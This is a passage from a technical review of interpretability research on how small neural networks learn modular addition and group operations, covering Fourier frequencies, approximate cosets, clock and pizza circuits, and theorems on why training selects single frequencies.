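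*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that such simple neurons are sufficient for addition mod an odd prime. If a one-layer ReLU network of these neurons has random, independent phases (the shifts expressed as angles), the probability that it gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. On average, each neuron adds a positive multiple of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n) to the score of c, and the other terms cancel.

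Because the phases are independent, averaging also removes any effect of the difference between a and b. If each neuron instead has the same phase for both inputs, the average becomes the pizza formula, which includes the factor |cos(πf(a − b)/n)|. The same type of neuron can thus produce either clock-like or pizza-like logits, depending on how the phases vary across the group.

### How many frequencies the template needs

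McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies are enough. They assume that a network draws m frequencies at random and gives each the same weight, so the correct answer scores m. Let δ be the required lead over every wrong answer, as a fraction of m, and ρ the required probability of achieving it. Their condition is

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

A lead of half the maximum score with probability 0.9 means setting δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. For n = 113, the top of the fraction is 12.67 and the bottom is 0.838, so m has to be at least 16. Less demanding settings give much smaller numbers:

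| Modulus n | Frequencies needed for δ = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 | Frequencies needed for δ = 0.156, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 14 | 5 |
| 113 | 16 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 10 |

The five transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds on addition mod 113 used three to five key frequencies, far fewer than 16. The second column is closer, but McCracken and colleagues chose its settings to reduce the condition to m > ln n, and they say it is unclear which values best describe a real network. The formula therefore does not predict how many frequencies a particular network will use. Its main prediction is that the number needed grows slowly with n. In the first column, multiplying n by ten adds only five or six frequencies.

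The derivation is partly heuristic. A wrong answer comes close to the correct one only if it is near the peak of the wave at most frequencies. McCracken and colleagues treat the list of frequencies as a random point in an m-dimensional cube and estimate how much of the cube produces such a near miss. They replace the top of each cosine with a parabola, which exaggerates the gap between the correct answer and wrong ones. At half a turn from the peak, the parabola gives a gap of 4.9, while the real gap is 2. They also use a shortened version of Stirling's approximation for factorials, which errs in the opposite direction and makes the required number of frequencies too large.

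McCracken and colleagues see the logarithm as a further link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because a number n has at most about log n factors. This parallel is loose, since the logarithm is only an upper limit in the exact theorem. The number of smaller calculations depends on how n factorises, so 66 needs three and 67 needs only one, whereas the aCRT needs about the same number of frequencies for both. Logarithmic growth would also be expected of many methods that combine clues of limited precision, just as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of n objects grows with log n.

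### From half the frequencies to a handful

To test the prediction, McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in networks trained on many moduli, up to 4,999 for networks without attention and 4,013 for transformers. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very closely for every architecture tested.

The training settings changed with n, so the fit does not isolate the effect of n. For the networks without attention, the hidden layer had 8n neurons. The learning rate fell from 0.01 for the smallest modulus to 0.0001 for the largest, and the weight decay fell by a factor of 10,000. McCracken and colleagues also found that wider and deeper networks tend to use fewer frequencies. The experiments therefore support slow growth, but different settings could change its rate.

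The one clear exception to logarithmic growth is a network with a single hidden layer and no embedding table, which receives each number as a one-hot list (a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else). Such networks learn about n/2 frequencies, which is every frequency available. Earlier theoretical work had predicted this, because using every frequency gives the correct answer the largest possible lead over the other answers. In experiments with moduli from 59 to 66, adding either a trainable embedding table or a second hidden layer reduced the number of frequencies from around thirty to a handful.

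The change with a trainable embedding is striking because one can multiply the embedding table into the first layer of weights, so it does not let the network compute anything new. The embeddings also had more dimensions than there were numbers to store, so the network did not have to compress the numbers. The cause must therefore lie in how training works, but McCracken and colleagues say they do not know what it is. Their claim about logarithmic growth covers only networks with a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer.

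### Fitting neurons in shallow and deep networks

The most direct tests measured how well the simple-neuron model, which uses one sine wave per input, fits trained neurons. For addition mod 59, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks for each combination of architecture and width, with hidden layers of 512 to about 16,000 neurons. The model fitted most pre-activations well, and the fit improved with width. In the narrower networks, many neurons also had a weaker second frequency, as Yip and colleagues had found. The model is therefore least accurate at the sizes that earlier researchers studied, 128 to 512 hidden neurons.

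McCracken and colleagues then replaced the neurons with their fitted waves to see whether the networks still worked. They tested networks with one to four layers across a wide grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds for each combination. A combination passed only if all ten networks kept 100 per cent accuracy after the replacement, and most combinations that had trained successfully passed. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because it means that whatever the waves leave out is not needed for correct answers.

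Sums of separate waves in a and b (first-order terms) were enough to fit the neurons in every layer of the networks without attention, but only in the first layer of transformers. From the second layer on, many transformer neurons also contained waves in a + b, which are second-order terms because they expand into products of sines and cosines. McCracken and colleagues had to fit a mixture of first- and second-order terms to keep the transformers accurate. First-order terms gave the best fit for almost all second-layer neurons in only a small part of the grid of training settings.

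The second-order terms do not contradict the template, because later layers can build on sums computed by earlier ones. But the template is a much weaker claim for those later layers, because the theorem is only that their neurons respond to linear combinations of approximate cosets, which must be true if the layer below consists of simple neurons. Deeper networks had lower losses and larger leads despite using fewer frequencies. McCracken and colleagues suggest that later layers correct the first layer's errors by repeating its calculation, but they did not test this explanation separately.

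Some first-layer neurons do not fit the model. In about a quarter of runs on addition mod 91, McCracken and colleagues found what they call fine-tuning neurons, which combine several multiples of one frequency, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. In the network they examined, deleting two groups of four such neurons had little effect on accuracy. Even among simple neurons, the phases within a group were evenly spaced only about half the time, although the argument for the combined cosine works best when they are.

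The same analysis explains some of the non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. In one network trained on addition mod 91, the two largest principal components both had frequency 35, and the next two both had frequency 8. Plotting the first component against the second gives a circle, but plotting the first against the third gives a looping curve, because their frequencies differ. McCracken and colleagues say this resolves all of Zhong and colleagues' questions about non-circular embeddings. But plotting components of different frequencies together would not alone make a network fail Zhong and colleagues' test, which checked each component separately.

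### Do networks prefer exact cosets?

If networks imitate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, one might expect them to favour exact cosets when these exist. The results depend on the modulus. When McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks on addition mod 66, every architecture learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than other frequencies. The researchers call this strong evidence for the aCRT because it suggests that networks tend towards the exact theorem.

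But they found no such preference for addition mod 91. Across 100,000 seeds, networks without attention learned all the frequencies about equally often, including the multiples of 7 and 13 that give exact cosets. The distribution was equally flat for 89, which is prime. They call this strong evidence too, because it suggests that networks solve prime and composite moduli in the same way. If both a preference for exact cosets and its absence support the aCRT, neither result is much of a test.

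The two results may still be compatible. With n = 66, frequencies 33 and 22 separate the numbers into two and three cosets, respectively, and McCracken and colleagues found that networks used noticeably fewer neurons for these frequencies. With n = 91, the smallest number of cosets is seven, which may reduce the number of neurons less. The reduction also varied among exact cosets in the mod 66 networks, and McCracken and colleagues do not settle why.

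### Discs and tori

The aCRT describes clock and pizza networks in the same terms, but it does not by itself show that their neurons receive the same information. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (ICLR 2026) examined this by studying all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. For each pair of inputs, the group's pre-activations define a point in a high-dimensional space, with one coordinate per neuron. They asked what shape the points for all pairs form.

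For simple neurons, the answer depends on the phases. Write θ for the angle of a, η for the angle of b, and φ for a neuron's phase. If the phase is the same for both inputs, the pre-activation is

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi)+\cos(\eta+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,(\cos\theta+\cos\eta)-\sin\varphi\,(\sin\theta+\sin\eta)$$

Only the two sums in brackets depend on the inputs, and every neuron in the group uses the same two. These sums are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza algorithm. The group's points therefore fill a flat disc, however many neurons the group contains.

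If the phases for a and b vary independently, the group retains the cosine and sine of each angle. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one angle gives the position around the ring and the other gives the position around the tube. Adding the cosines together and the sines together flattens the torus into the disc. Before the ReLU, simple neurons can therefore produce a torus or a disc, but not the clock's circle, where a point depends only on a + b.

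Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this prediction on the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the group they examined, and the points formed a disc. Nobody had reported a pizza disc in a clock network before. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had treated as characteristic of the pizza.

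Networks that concatenate the two embeddings produced a torus, with four components that each explained about a quarter of the variance. Each neuron in these networks has separate weights for the two inputs, so the phases don't have to match. When a network adds the embeddings first, each neuron applies the same weights to both, so the phases must be equal. Transformers fall between these cases, but their architecture also favours equal phases.

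For a broader comparison of the architectures, they trained 703 networks of each type on addition mod 59 and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. For neurons with equal phases, this peak occurs where a = b. The peaks were concentrated around a = b in both types of transformer, exactly at a = b in the networks that add the embeddings, and spread across all pairs in the side-by-side networks. In networks with up to three layers, the shapes also changed similarly, from a disc or torus in the first layer to something close to a circle in the logits.

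### What remains of the clock

These results weaken the original contrast, because Zhong and colleagues' clock network does not follow the clock algorithm in its first-layer pre-activations. But similar pre-activations do not always lead to similar logits. Zhong and colleagues found that the correct logits depended much less on a − b in the clock network than in the pizza network, so some later step in the clock network must remove most of this dependence. Yip and colleagues found weaker waves at twice the main frequency, which are one way to remove it.

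Attention still does some multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention combine a simple neuron's waves with a second-order wave in a + b. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. Such a term can matter even if it accounts for little of the variance, as Chughtai and colleagues' S₅ network showed. The replacement tests are therefore more informative than the share of variance. In those tests, first-layer neurons without second-order terms were usually enough for perfect accuracy.

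Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also reconsidered Zhong and colleagues' two metrics and concluded that these mainly detect whether neurons have different phases for a and b. Networks that add the embeddings and networks that place them side by side were at opposite extremes on both metrics. Networks with ordinary attention covered a wide range in between and overlapped with constant-attention networks.

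They measured the distances between architectures with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical:

| Architectures compared | Where neurons respond most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
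| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair in every column. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two transformers are very close under all metrics, but they also label the value of 0.78 in the middle column a very strong difference. Gradient symmetricity therefore separates the two kinds of attention fairly well on average, even though it misclassifies some individual networks.

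Architectures that produce a torus also differ from those that produce a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened torus, and so regard all four architectures as computing the same map from pairs of angles to a circle. But flattening loses information, because pairs of opposite inputs that are separate on the torus all land at the centre of the disc. Side-by-side networks therefore avoid the pizza's weakness without multiplying the inputs before the ReLU, which explains why Zhong and colleagues found that these networks' logits resembled those of a clock.

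Other researchers have not settled on whether these networks share one algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying all the known addition algorithms, but also says that the pizza, an alternative to the clock, shows the task has several algorithmic solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) likewise describes the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures learn.

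### From modular addition to other groups

McCracken and colleagues also argue that their result connects modular addition with permutation groups. Stander and colleagues had found coset circuits in networks trained on S₅ and S₆, and every exact coset is also an approximate one. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn coset circuits or, more generally, approximate coset circuits.

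McCracken and colleagues trained no permutation networks, so this extension is only as strong as the coset account. Wu and colleagues found that cosets alone do not determine how the neurons combine, and that applies here too. The definition of an approximate coset also relies on taking steps of size d around a circle. Permutation groups have no single natural circle, so a general theory would need another way to decide which elements are close together. McCracken and colleagues suggest using distances on Cayley graphs, in which the points are group elements and each line joins an element to its product with a chosen element. They acknowledge that not studying any groups between the two extremes is a core limitation.

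Several of the same researchers have since begun to fill this gap. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues studied the rotations and reflections of regular polygons. They found that in networks without attention, the neurons' pre-activations concentrate on exact and approximate cosets. A longer paper at ICML 2026, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, extends the result to transformers. It reports that both architectures need only a logarithmic number of neuron groups, each corresponding to a Cayley graph and computing the answer's equivalence class. The logits then combine these partial answers linearly, as in the aCRT.

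Dihedral groups are a useful test because the order of the inputs matters. They are also a fairly easy test, since half of their elements are rotations, which form a cyclic group, as in modular addition. Finding approximate cosets in a group with no large cyclic part would be more surprising.

Two other studies looked at different groups. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained to add lists of numbers, with every entry taken mod the same prime, learn a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, with neurons that fire only on cosets. The other study examined alternating groups, which consist of the even permutations, and is described in a July 2026 abstract on the website of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Its neuron groups corresponded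 to Schreier coset graphs, whose points are cosets instead of single elements. This study is the closest of the four to the permutation networks on which the original extension relied. Wei worked on all four, so they are not independent replications.

An outside test, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, gives less support to the coset explanation. Its author, who describes it as a first interpretability project, trained transformers on a dihedral group and a related group, each with 104 elements. A linear classifier could often identify from a network's activations which coset contained the product. But a classifier that used only the irreps on which the network relied did at least as well, and the author concluded that cosets add nothing to the explanation.

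This result is only weak evidence against the conjecture. Coset neurons that each concentrate on one irrep, like those in permutation networks, would produce the same result, because the irreps would already contain the coset information. The test also covered only normal subgroups, so it left out the dihedral group's 52 subgroups that are each generated by a single reflection.

The theorem by He and colleagues that training drives each neuron towards a single irrep does not establish the conjecture either. In modular addition, a single-frequency neuron automatically fires on approximate cosets, but in noncommutative groups, specialising in one irrep does not guarantee that a neuron responds to cosets.

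## Why training selects particular frequencies and representations

Neurons that respond to a single frequency or irrep appear in almost all the networks described so far, whichever algorithm researchers attribute to them. Reverse-engineering can show that these neurons exist, but not why training produces them. The task may require them, the architecture may favour them, or the training method may find them before other solutions. If the task requires them, they should still appear under a different training method, but they might not if the original method is the cause.

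Theorists have mostly simplified the network until they can solve its equations. They usually replace the ReLU with a squaring function, which multiplies the waves directly.

### The largest-margin solution

In 2023, Andrey Gromov gave an explicit solution to modular addition that uses one hidden layer of squaring neurons with cosine weights. It showed that single-frequency neurons can solve the task, but not that training will find them. Other squaring networks fit every example with weights that mix many frequencies.

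In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani and colleagues asked which solution has the largest margin. The margin is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer, on the input where this lead is smallest. Larger weights increase the margin, so they compared networks whose weights have the same overall size. They proved that if n is an odd prime and the network has at least 4(n − 1) squaring neurons, every largest-margin solution for the full addition table mod n has single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency. For addition mod 113, the proof applies to networks with at least 448 neurons.

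The first property holds because a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies three amplitudes, one from each input's weights and one from the output weights. If a neuron splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83. Together, the two products contribute 71 per cent of what a single frequency would.

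The second property holds because a largest-margin network gives all the wrong answers the same score. A list of scores with one peak and equal values everywhere else contains every frequency.

The theorem measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with a squaring activation and the cubic penalty, almost all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty, the share was typically around 90 per cent.

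The link to training is also incomplete, because gradient descent might not reach the networks with the lowest possible penalised loss. Those networks approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero. The transformers that use only a handful of frequencies are clearly not largest-margin solutions in this sense.

Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for some groups whose irreps can all be written with real numbers, including S₃, S₄ and S₅. Each neuron uses one irrep, and the network as a whole uses every nontrivial one. For S₅, the theorem requires 1,190 neurons, more than nine times as many as Chughtai and colleagues' networks had. Those networks can therefore lack the six-dimensional irrep without contradicting the theorem.

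### Exact solutions built from small parts

Gromov's construction assumed an infinitely wide network. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, NeurIPS 2025) showed how to build exact finite-width solutions for commutative groups. The networks again have squaring neurons, but the loss is the squared error against a target that is high for the correct answer and equal for all others. Reaching zero loss therefore requires every frequency. Cross-entropy, the loss in most of the experiments, can become very small with fewer frequencies, because the correct answer's score only needs to exceed the others by a large enough margin.

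Tian wrote the squared loss in terms of sums over the neurons, where each neuron contributes a product of three Fourier coefficients. A network solves the task perfectly if certain sums equal 1 and the others equal 0. Two small networks that each meet only some of these conditions can be combined by pairing every neuron of one with every neuron of the other and multiplying their coefficients. Each sum in the new network is the product of the corresponding sums in the two original networks, so it is 0 if either of those is 0.

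Combining a three-neuron part with a two-neuron part gives a solution with six neurons per frequency. A smaller solution uses six neurons for one frequency and four for each of the others, for a total of 2n neurons when n is odd. Memorising the table with one neuron per entry takes n² neurons. For n = 127, these totals are 254 and 16,129.

Tian compared these constructions with networks of 512 neurons trained with weight decay on 90 per cent of the table. About 95 per cent of the solutions at individual frequencies matched the constructions. The four-neuron form made up 47 per cent of the matching solutions for n = 23 and 83 per cent for n = 127.

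These networks were too narrow for the memorising solution, which needs 529 neurons even for n = 23. But a network with 1,024 neurons also settled mostly on four or six neurons per frequency.

Tian proved that when a larger solution is built by multiplying a smaller one, a path of zero loss connects the two. Weight decay can therefore favour the smaller solution without reducing accuracy. The proof doesn't show that training follows this path, and Tian left open whether such a path leads away from memorisation. The algebra also doesn't explain why some of the constructed solutions never appeared in training.

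### How one frequency wins inside a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the weights during training. The main experiment trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on the full table for addition mod 23. The neurons had single frequencies and output phases twice their input phases, as in many of Yip and colleagues' transformers, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared.

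For the theory, they used squaring neurons, cross-entropy, the full table and very small random starting weights. At first, such a network gives all answers nearly equal probability, so the neurons barely affect one another's training. The frequencies within a neuron also develop separately. If α is the size of a wave in the input weights, β is its size in the output weights, and D is twice the input phase minus the output phase, then approximately

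$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2n\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = n\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -n\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

When D is near zero, both sizes grow. When D is near 180 degrees, they shrink until the phases have turned far enough. If the waves start at the same size, D moves towards zero, and it moves faster as the waves grow.

A frequency's weights also grow faster as they get larger. Once the phases are aligned and α = √2β, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2nβ², so β grows faster than exponentially. If β starts 10 per cent larger for one frequency than for another, the smaller β grows only elevenfold in the time the larger one takes to become infinite. Real weights stay finite because the approximation fails once the network starts giving confident answers, but by then one frequency can dominate.

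He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. They proved that if all frequencies start with the same size, the one with the smallest phase error very probably wins. In a later paper on group composition, He and colleagues proved that the largest frequency wins if all phases start aligned, for commutative groups with an odd number of elements. When sizes and phases are both random, the evidence comes from simulation.

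This analysis describes the weights as waves from the start, whereas *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data. In the full table, the correct answers for a given a are the answers for a = 0, shifted by a places. Shifting a wave around the circle changes only its phase, so its frequency stays the same and the training equations separate by frequency. The task's symmetry therefore determines which patterns can compete, and the starting weights determine which pattern dominates each neuron.

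Squared activations simplify the proofs, but He et al. found that they often make training unstable because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest. ReLU networks trained reliably, but the proof for ReLU covers only a single gradient step. It shows that a neuron with frequency k is also pushed towards multiples of k, with a weaker force that falls with the square of the multiple. The proof restricts the output weights to odd multiples, but in the experiment the input weights had this pattern instead.

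### How the phases combine

As in the integration account, the neurons' phase-dependent terms have to cancel when the network adds up their outputs. He and colleagues prove that they do if every frequency has the same number of neurons, all neurons have the same strength, and the phases within each frequency balance out. The score of answer c is then proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{n}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \frac{n}{4}\,\big([c = 2a] + [c = 2b]\big)$$

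where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds mod n and 0 otherwise. For 10 + 3 mod 23, the correct answer, 13, scores 10.5. The numbers 20 and 6, which are twice the two inputs, score 4.75, and all the others score −1. He and colleagues call this a flawed indicator function.

The false peaks come from the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), the square of the factor in the pizza formula. Summing over all the frequencies does not remove this factor, but the correct answer still scores highest.

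In the simplified equations, the even spread of phases comes from the random starting weights, so training does not have to create it. If the input and output phases start out uniformly random, the input phases are still uniform after training, while each output phase has moved to twice the corresponding input phase. A network needs many neurons for the spread to be close to even.

To measure how much this diversity helps, He and colleagues hand-built networks of 128 squaring neurons of equal strength. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. Confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing.

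They also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, as Stander and colleagues had done with the absolute value. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing, with x or x³. The network therefore relies on the |x|/2 part of the ReLU. This supports using squaring neurons to explain the finished circuit, though it doesn't show that ReLU networks learn the circuit in the same way as networks with squaring neurons.

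### The same competition in other groups

The group-composition paper, from June 2026, extends the single-frequency result to any finite group. Its networks have squaring neurons with separate weights for the two inputs, start from random weights and train on the full table. The paper divides training into two stages. In the first, the weight vectors can turn but not change length. In the second, their directions stay fixed and only the neurons' strengths change.

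During the first stage, each neuron increases a quantity that the paper calls its energy:

$$\Omega = \sum_\rho d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_\rho^*\,B_\rho A_\rho\big)$$

Here A, B and C are the Fourier coefficients of the left, right and output weights, d is the irrep's dimension, the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and the sum excludes the trivial irrep. As in modular addition, each term multiplies three sets of weights, which favors concentrating the weights on a few irreps.

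He and colleagues classified the points where this process can stop. Some can be reached only from starting weights that have probability zero. Others use several irreps or matrices of rank above one and are unstable, so a small change in the weights can move training away from them. A random start therefore leads with probability one to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if different) and coefficient matrices of rank one. The output matrix is also proportional to the product BA, which for modular addition means the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

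This theorem applies to each neuron and any finite group, but it uses an approximation to cross-entropy for small outputs. The approximation stays accurate for any fixed training time if the outputs are small enough, but the theorem describes the limit of infinite training time.

For noncommutative groups, He and colleagues do not prove that the neurons together give correct answers. Their theorem about the second stage shows that the loss falls to zero if the correct answer already has the highest score. In an experiment on a noncommutative group with 21 elements, the network did reach perfect accuracy.

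They also prove a result for commutative groups with an odd number of elements, when the two inputs share their weights. Each neuron is then equally likely to learn any nontrivial irrep, the phases are uniformly distributed, and a sufficiently wide network answers every input correctly. This fits McCracken and colleagues' finding that networks trained on addition mod 91 learned all frequencies about equally often. Relabelling the numbers cannot explain that finding, because it never turns a frequency that is a multiple of 7 or 13 into one that is not. The theorem does not cover addition mod 66, where some frequencies were more common, because 66 is even.

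Irreps of a noncommutative group can differ in dimension, which gives them different advantages in training. A low-dimensional irrep can reach a higher energy, while a higher-dimensional one starts with a larger share of the random weights, because a d-dimensional irrep has d² matrix entries. He and colleagues attribute their S₄ networks' preference for higher-dimensional irreps to this larger initial share.

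The ReLU networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S₅ showed roughly the opposite preference, so the group alone does not determine the order. These networks were narrower and were trained with weight decay on only 40 per cent of the table, and nobody has isolated which difference matters.

### A neuron that settles on no frequency

A neuron may never settle on a frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved this for any prime modulus of at least 5, in a network with one ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

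In the counterexample, the neuron is active only for the input 0 + 0, and its output weights lower the score of the correct answer, 0. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to turn the neuron off. Its pre-activation for 0 + 0 falls to zero in finite time, and no other input activates it. All gradients are then zero, so the weights never change again.

Each of the three lists of weights now has one value at 0 and another everywhere else. Such a list contains all frequencies equally, so each has a share of 2/(n − 1). For n = 5, the two frequencies have half each, and for n = 113, each of the 56 has 1.8 per cent.

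The same thing happens from all nearby starting weights, so it has a positive probability under random initialisation. Memana does not estimate this probability, and the example requires special starting weights for which only one table entry activates the neuron.

An appendix that GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited gives a second example of failure, in which the neuron stays active and memorises one table entry, and its weights again approach an equal mix of frequencies. The appendix also covers ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps, but not Adam or random batches. All the examples rely on an activation that is exactly zero for negative inputs, so the question remains open for activations that are positive everywhere.

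This result is consistent with the theorems about squaring neurons, which have no such dead region. It is also consistent with large ReLU networks learning Fourier features, because other neurons can still solve the task. Chughtai and colleagues' main S₅ network had two neurons that were always off. With weight decay, such a neuron's weights would shrink towards zero but keep their proportions, so it could disappear without specialising in a frequency.

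### Weight decay and incomplete data

Most of these theorems assume the full table, so they cannot explain how a network generalises to inputs it has not seen. Two papers from October 2026 partly address this. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* estimates how missing and mislabelled examples affect the early training equations. The errors average to zero, and mislabelling a share of the examples weakens the main Fourier term by the same share. The estimate requires small starting weights and an activation that is smooth near zero, which excludes ReLU.

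In this account, weight decay sets a threshold that a frequency must grow quickly enough to pass. Neurons in which no frequency does so shrink towards zero. The experiments used 80 per cent of the table, with a tenth of those labels replaced at random:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training examples, but 0% test accuracy |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all training examples and generalises |
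| 0.0005 | Generalises and ignores the wrong labels |
| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) studied ReLU networks trained on partial data. They measured the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' outputs that depends only on a + b. They proved that, for primes from 101 upwards, a sufficiently wide network can classify every training example correctly while this share rises by almost ten percentage points and accuracy on unseen inputs goes from zero to 100 per cent. Throughout, the training loss stays within about 0.02 of the loss from guessing.

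The proof uses specially constructed starting weights and an unusual training method in which every step has a fixed length before weight decay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do not prove that a random start leads to such weights, but they saw similar behaviour in 20 randomly initialised networks trained on addition mod 31, where the share rose from about 2 to 12 per cent. The proof gives an example of the gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues saw during circuit formation, but it does not show that each neuron will end up with a single frequency.

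### Proved and observed regularities

The results depend on different assumptions:

| Result | Neurons | Training or selection rule | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature emergence via margin maximization* | Squaring, at least 4(n − 1) for modular addition | Largest margin with a cubic size limit | Full |
| Tian | Squaring, 2n are enough for odd n | Zero squared error; weight decay favours smaller solutions | Full |
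| He and colleagues, modular addition | Squaring, many needed for an even spread | Cross-entropy, small random start, no weight decay | Full |
| He and colleagues, groups | Squaring, any number for the single-irrep result | Approximate cross-entropy, weight vectors of fixed length | Full |
| *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | Smooth near zero, wide | Cross-entropy, small random start, weight decay | Full, with an estimate for partial and noisy data |
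| Memana | One ReLU | Cross-entropy, no weight decay | Full |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | ReLU, wide | Cross-entropy, fixed-length steps, constructed start | Partial |

None of these proofs covers the usual experiment, in which a ReLU network with trained embeddings starts from random weights and learns from part of the table under weight decay. For squaring neurons, theorists have proved that training selects one frequency or irrep per neuron and aligns the phases, at least under the simplified equations. For ReLU networks, these patterns have been observed but not proved, and Memana's counterexample shows that they cannot hold for every neuron in every run. Delayed generalisation from a random start has also been observed but not proved.

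There is also no proof of why many networks use so few frequencies. If each of the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer had been assigned one of the 56 frequencies independently at random, the chance of even one frequency being absent would have been about half a per cent, yet the transformer used only five. The neurons' frequencies are not independent, because the neurons share a trained embedding table, but no theorem yet shows how this sharing reduces the number of frequencies to a handful or makes it grow logarithmically with n.

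The variation between seeds is easier to explain. When n is prime, all frequencies are equally suited to the task, and in the simplified equations the random starting weights determine which are selected. A wide network with no embedding table can learn every frequency, so a new seed changes only which neurons carry which frequency. In a network that keeps only a few frequencies, a new seed can change the whole set. The irreps of S₅ are not equally likely to be learned, and no theorem yet predicts their probabilities in the ReLU networks that researchers have reverse-engineered.

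## What the results imply for universality in other models

Networks trained on modular addition have much in common, but they differ in their frequencies and sometimes in how they combine their inputs. Whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on which of these differences the description of the algorithm includes. A claim of universality therefore means little without that description.

McCracken and colleagues blame much of the earlier disagreement on this ambiguity. They refer to a scheme associated with the neuroscientist David Marr, which separates the problem a system solves (the computational level), how it solves it (the algorithmic level) and how its physical parts carry out the solution (the implementational level). Nanda, Chughtai and their colleagues had used "algorithm" for what a network does at a single frequency or irrep. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy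 of the whole network, so different kinds of circuit can implement the same algorithm.

### Six levels of description

Three levels are too few to sort the findings on these networks. The table uses six, from the most abstract to the most specific:

| Level | Where networks agree | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | Networks that generalise answer almost every input correctly | How far the correct answer leads, and on which inputs the lead is small |
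| Abstract template | Clock, pizza and side-by-side networks all add up scores from several frequencies, each of which narrows the answer | Networks with one hidden layer and no embedding table use every frequency; permutation networks fit only if exact cosets count as a special case |
| Form of the logits | In modular addition, each frequency contributes a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)) | The multiple depends strongly on a − b in pizza networks and much less in clock networks; on S₅, characters explain 39 to 85 per cent of the variance |
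| Shape of the internal representation | A disc in the first layer of both kinds of transformer and of networks that add the embeddings | A torus in networks that place the embeddings side by side |
| Form of single neurons | In modular addition, most first-layer neurons respond to a wave in a plus a wave in b; in permutation networks, most are nearly constant on cosets | Weaker second frequencies in narrow networks, waves in a + b in later transformer layers, a few neurons that never fire |
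| Chosen frequencies or irreps | Most neurons keep to one; S₅ networks most often use sign and standard | Which ones, and how many: from 3 to 15 frequencies for addition mod 113 |

Networks don't always agree more at higher levels of description. Side-by-side networks and transformers have first-layer neurons of the same form, but the neurons' phases are related differently, so the neurons as a group produce different shapes. Someone examining one neuron at a time would therefore find the networks more alike than someone examining the whole group.

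### How much an abstract claim rules out

The case for abstraction is that it reveals common features that detailed descriptions hide. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in a published clock network by comparing networks at the level of waves and phases. The same approach led McCracken and colleagues to run experiments that could have failed, such as replacing neurons with fitted waves.

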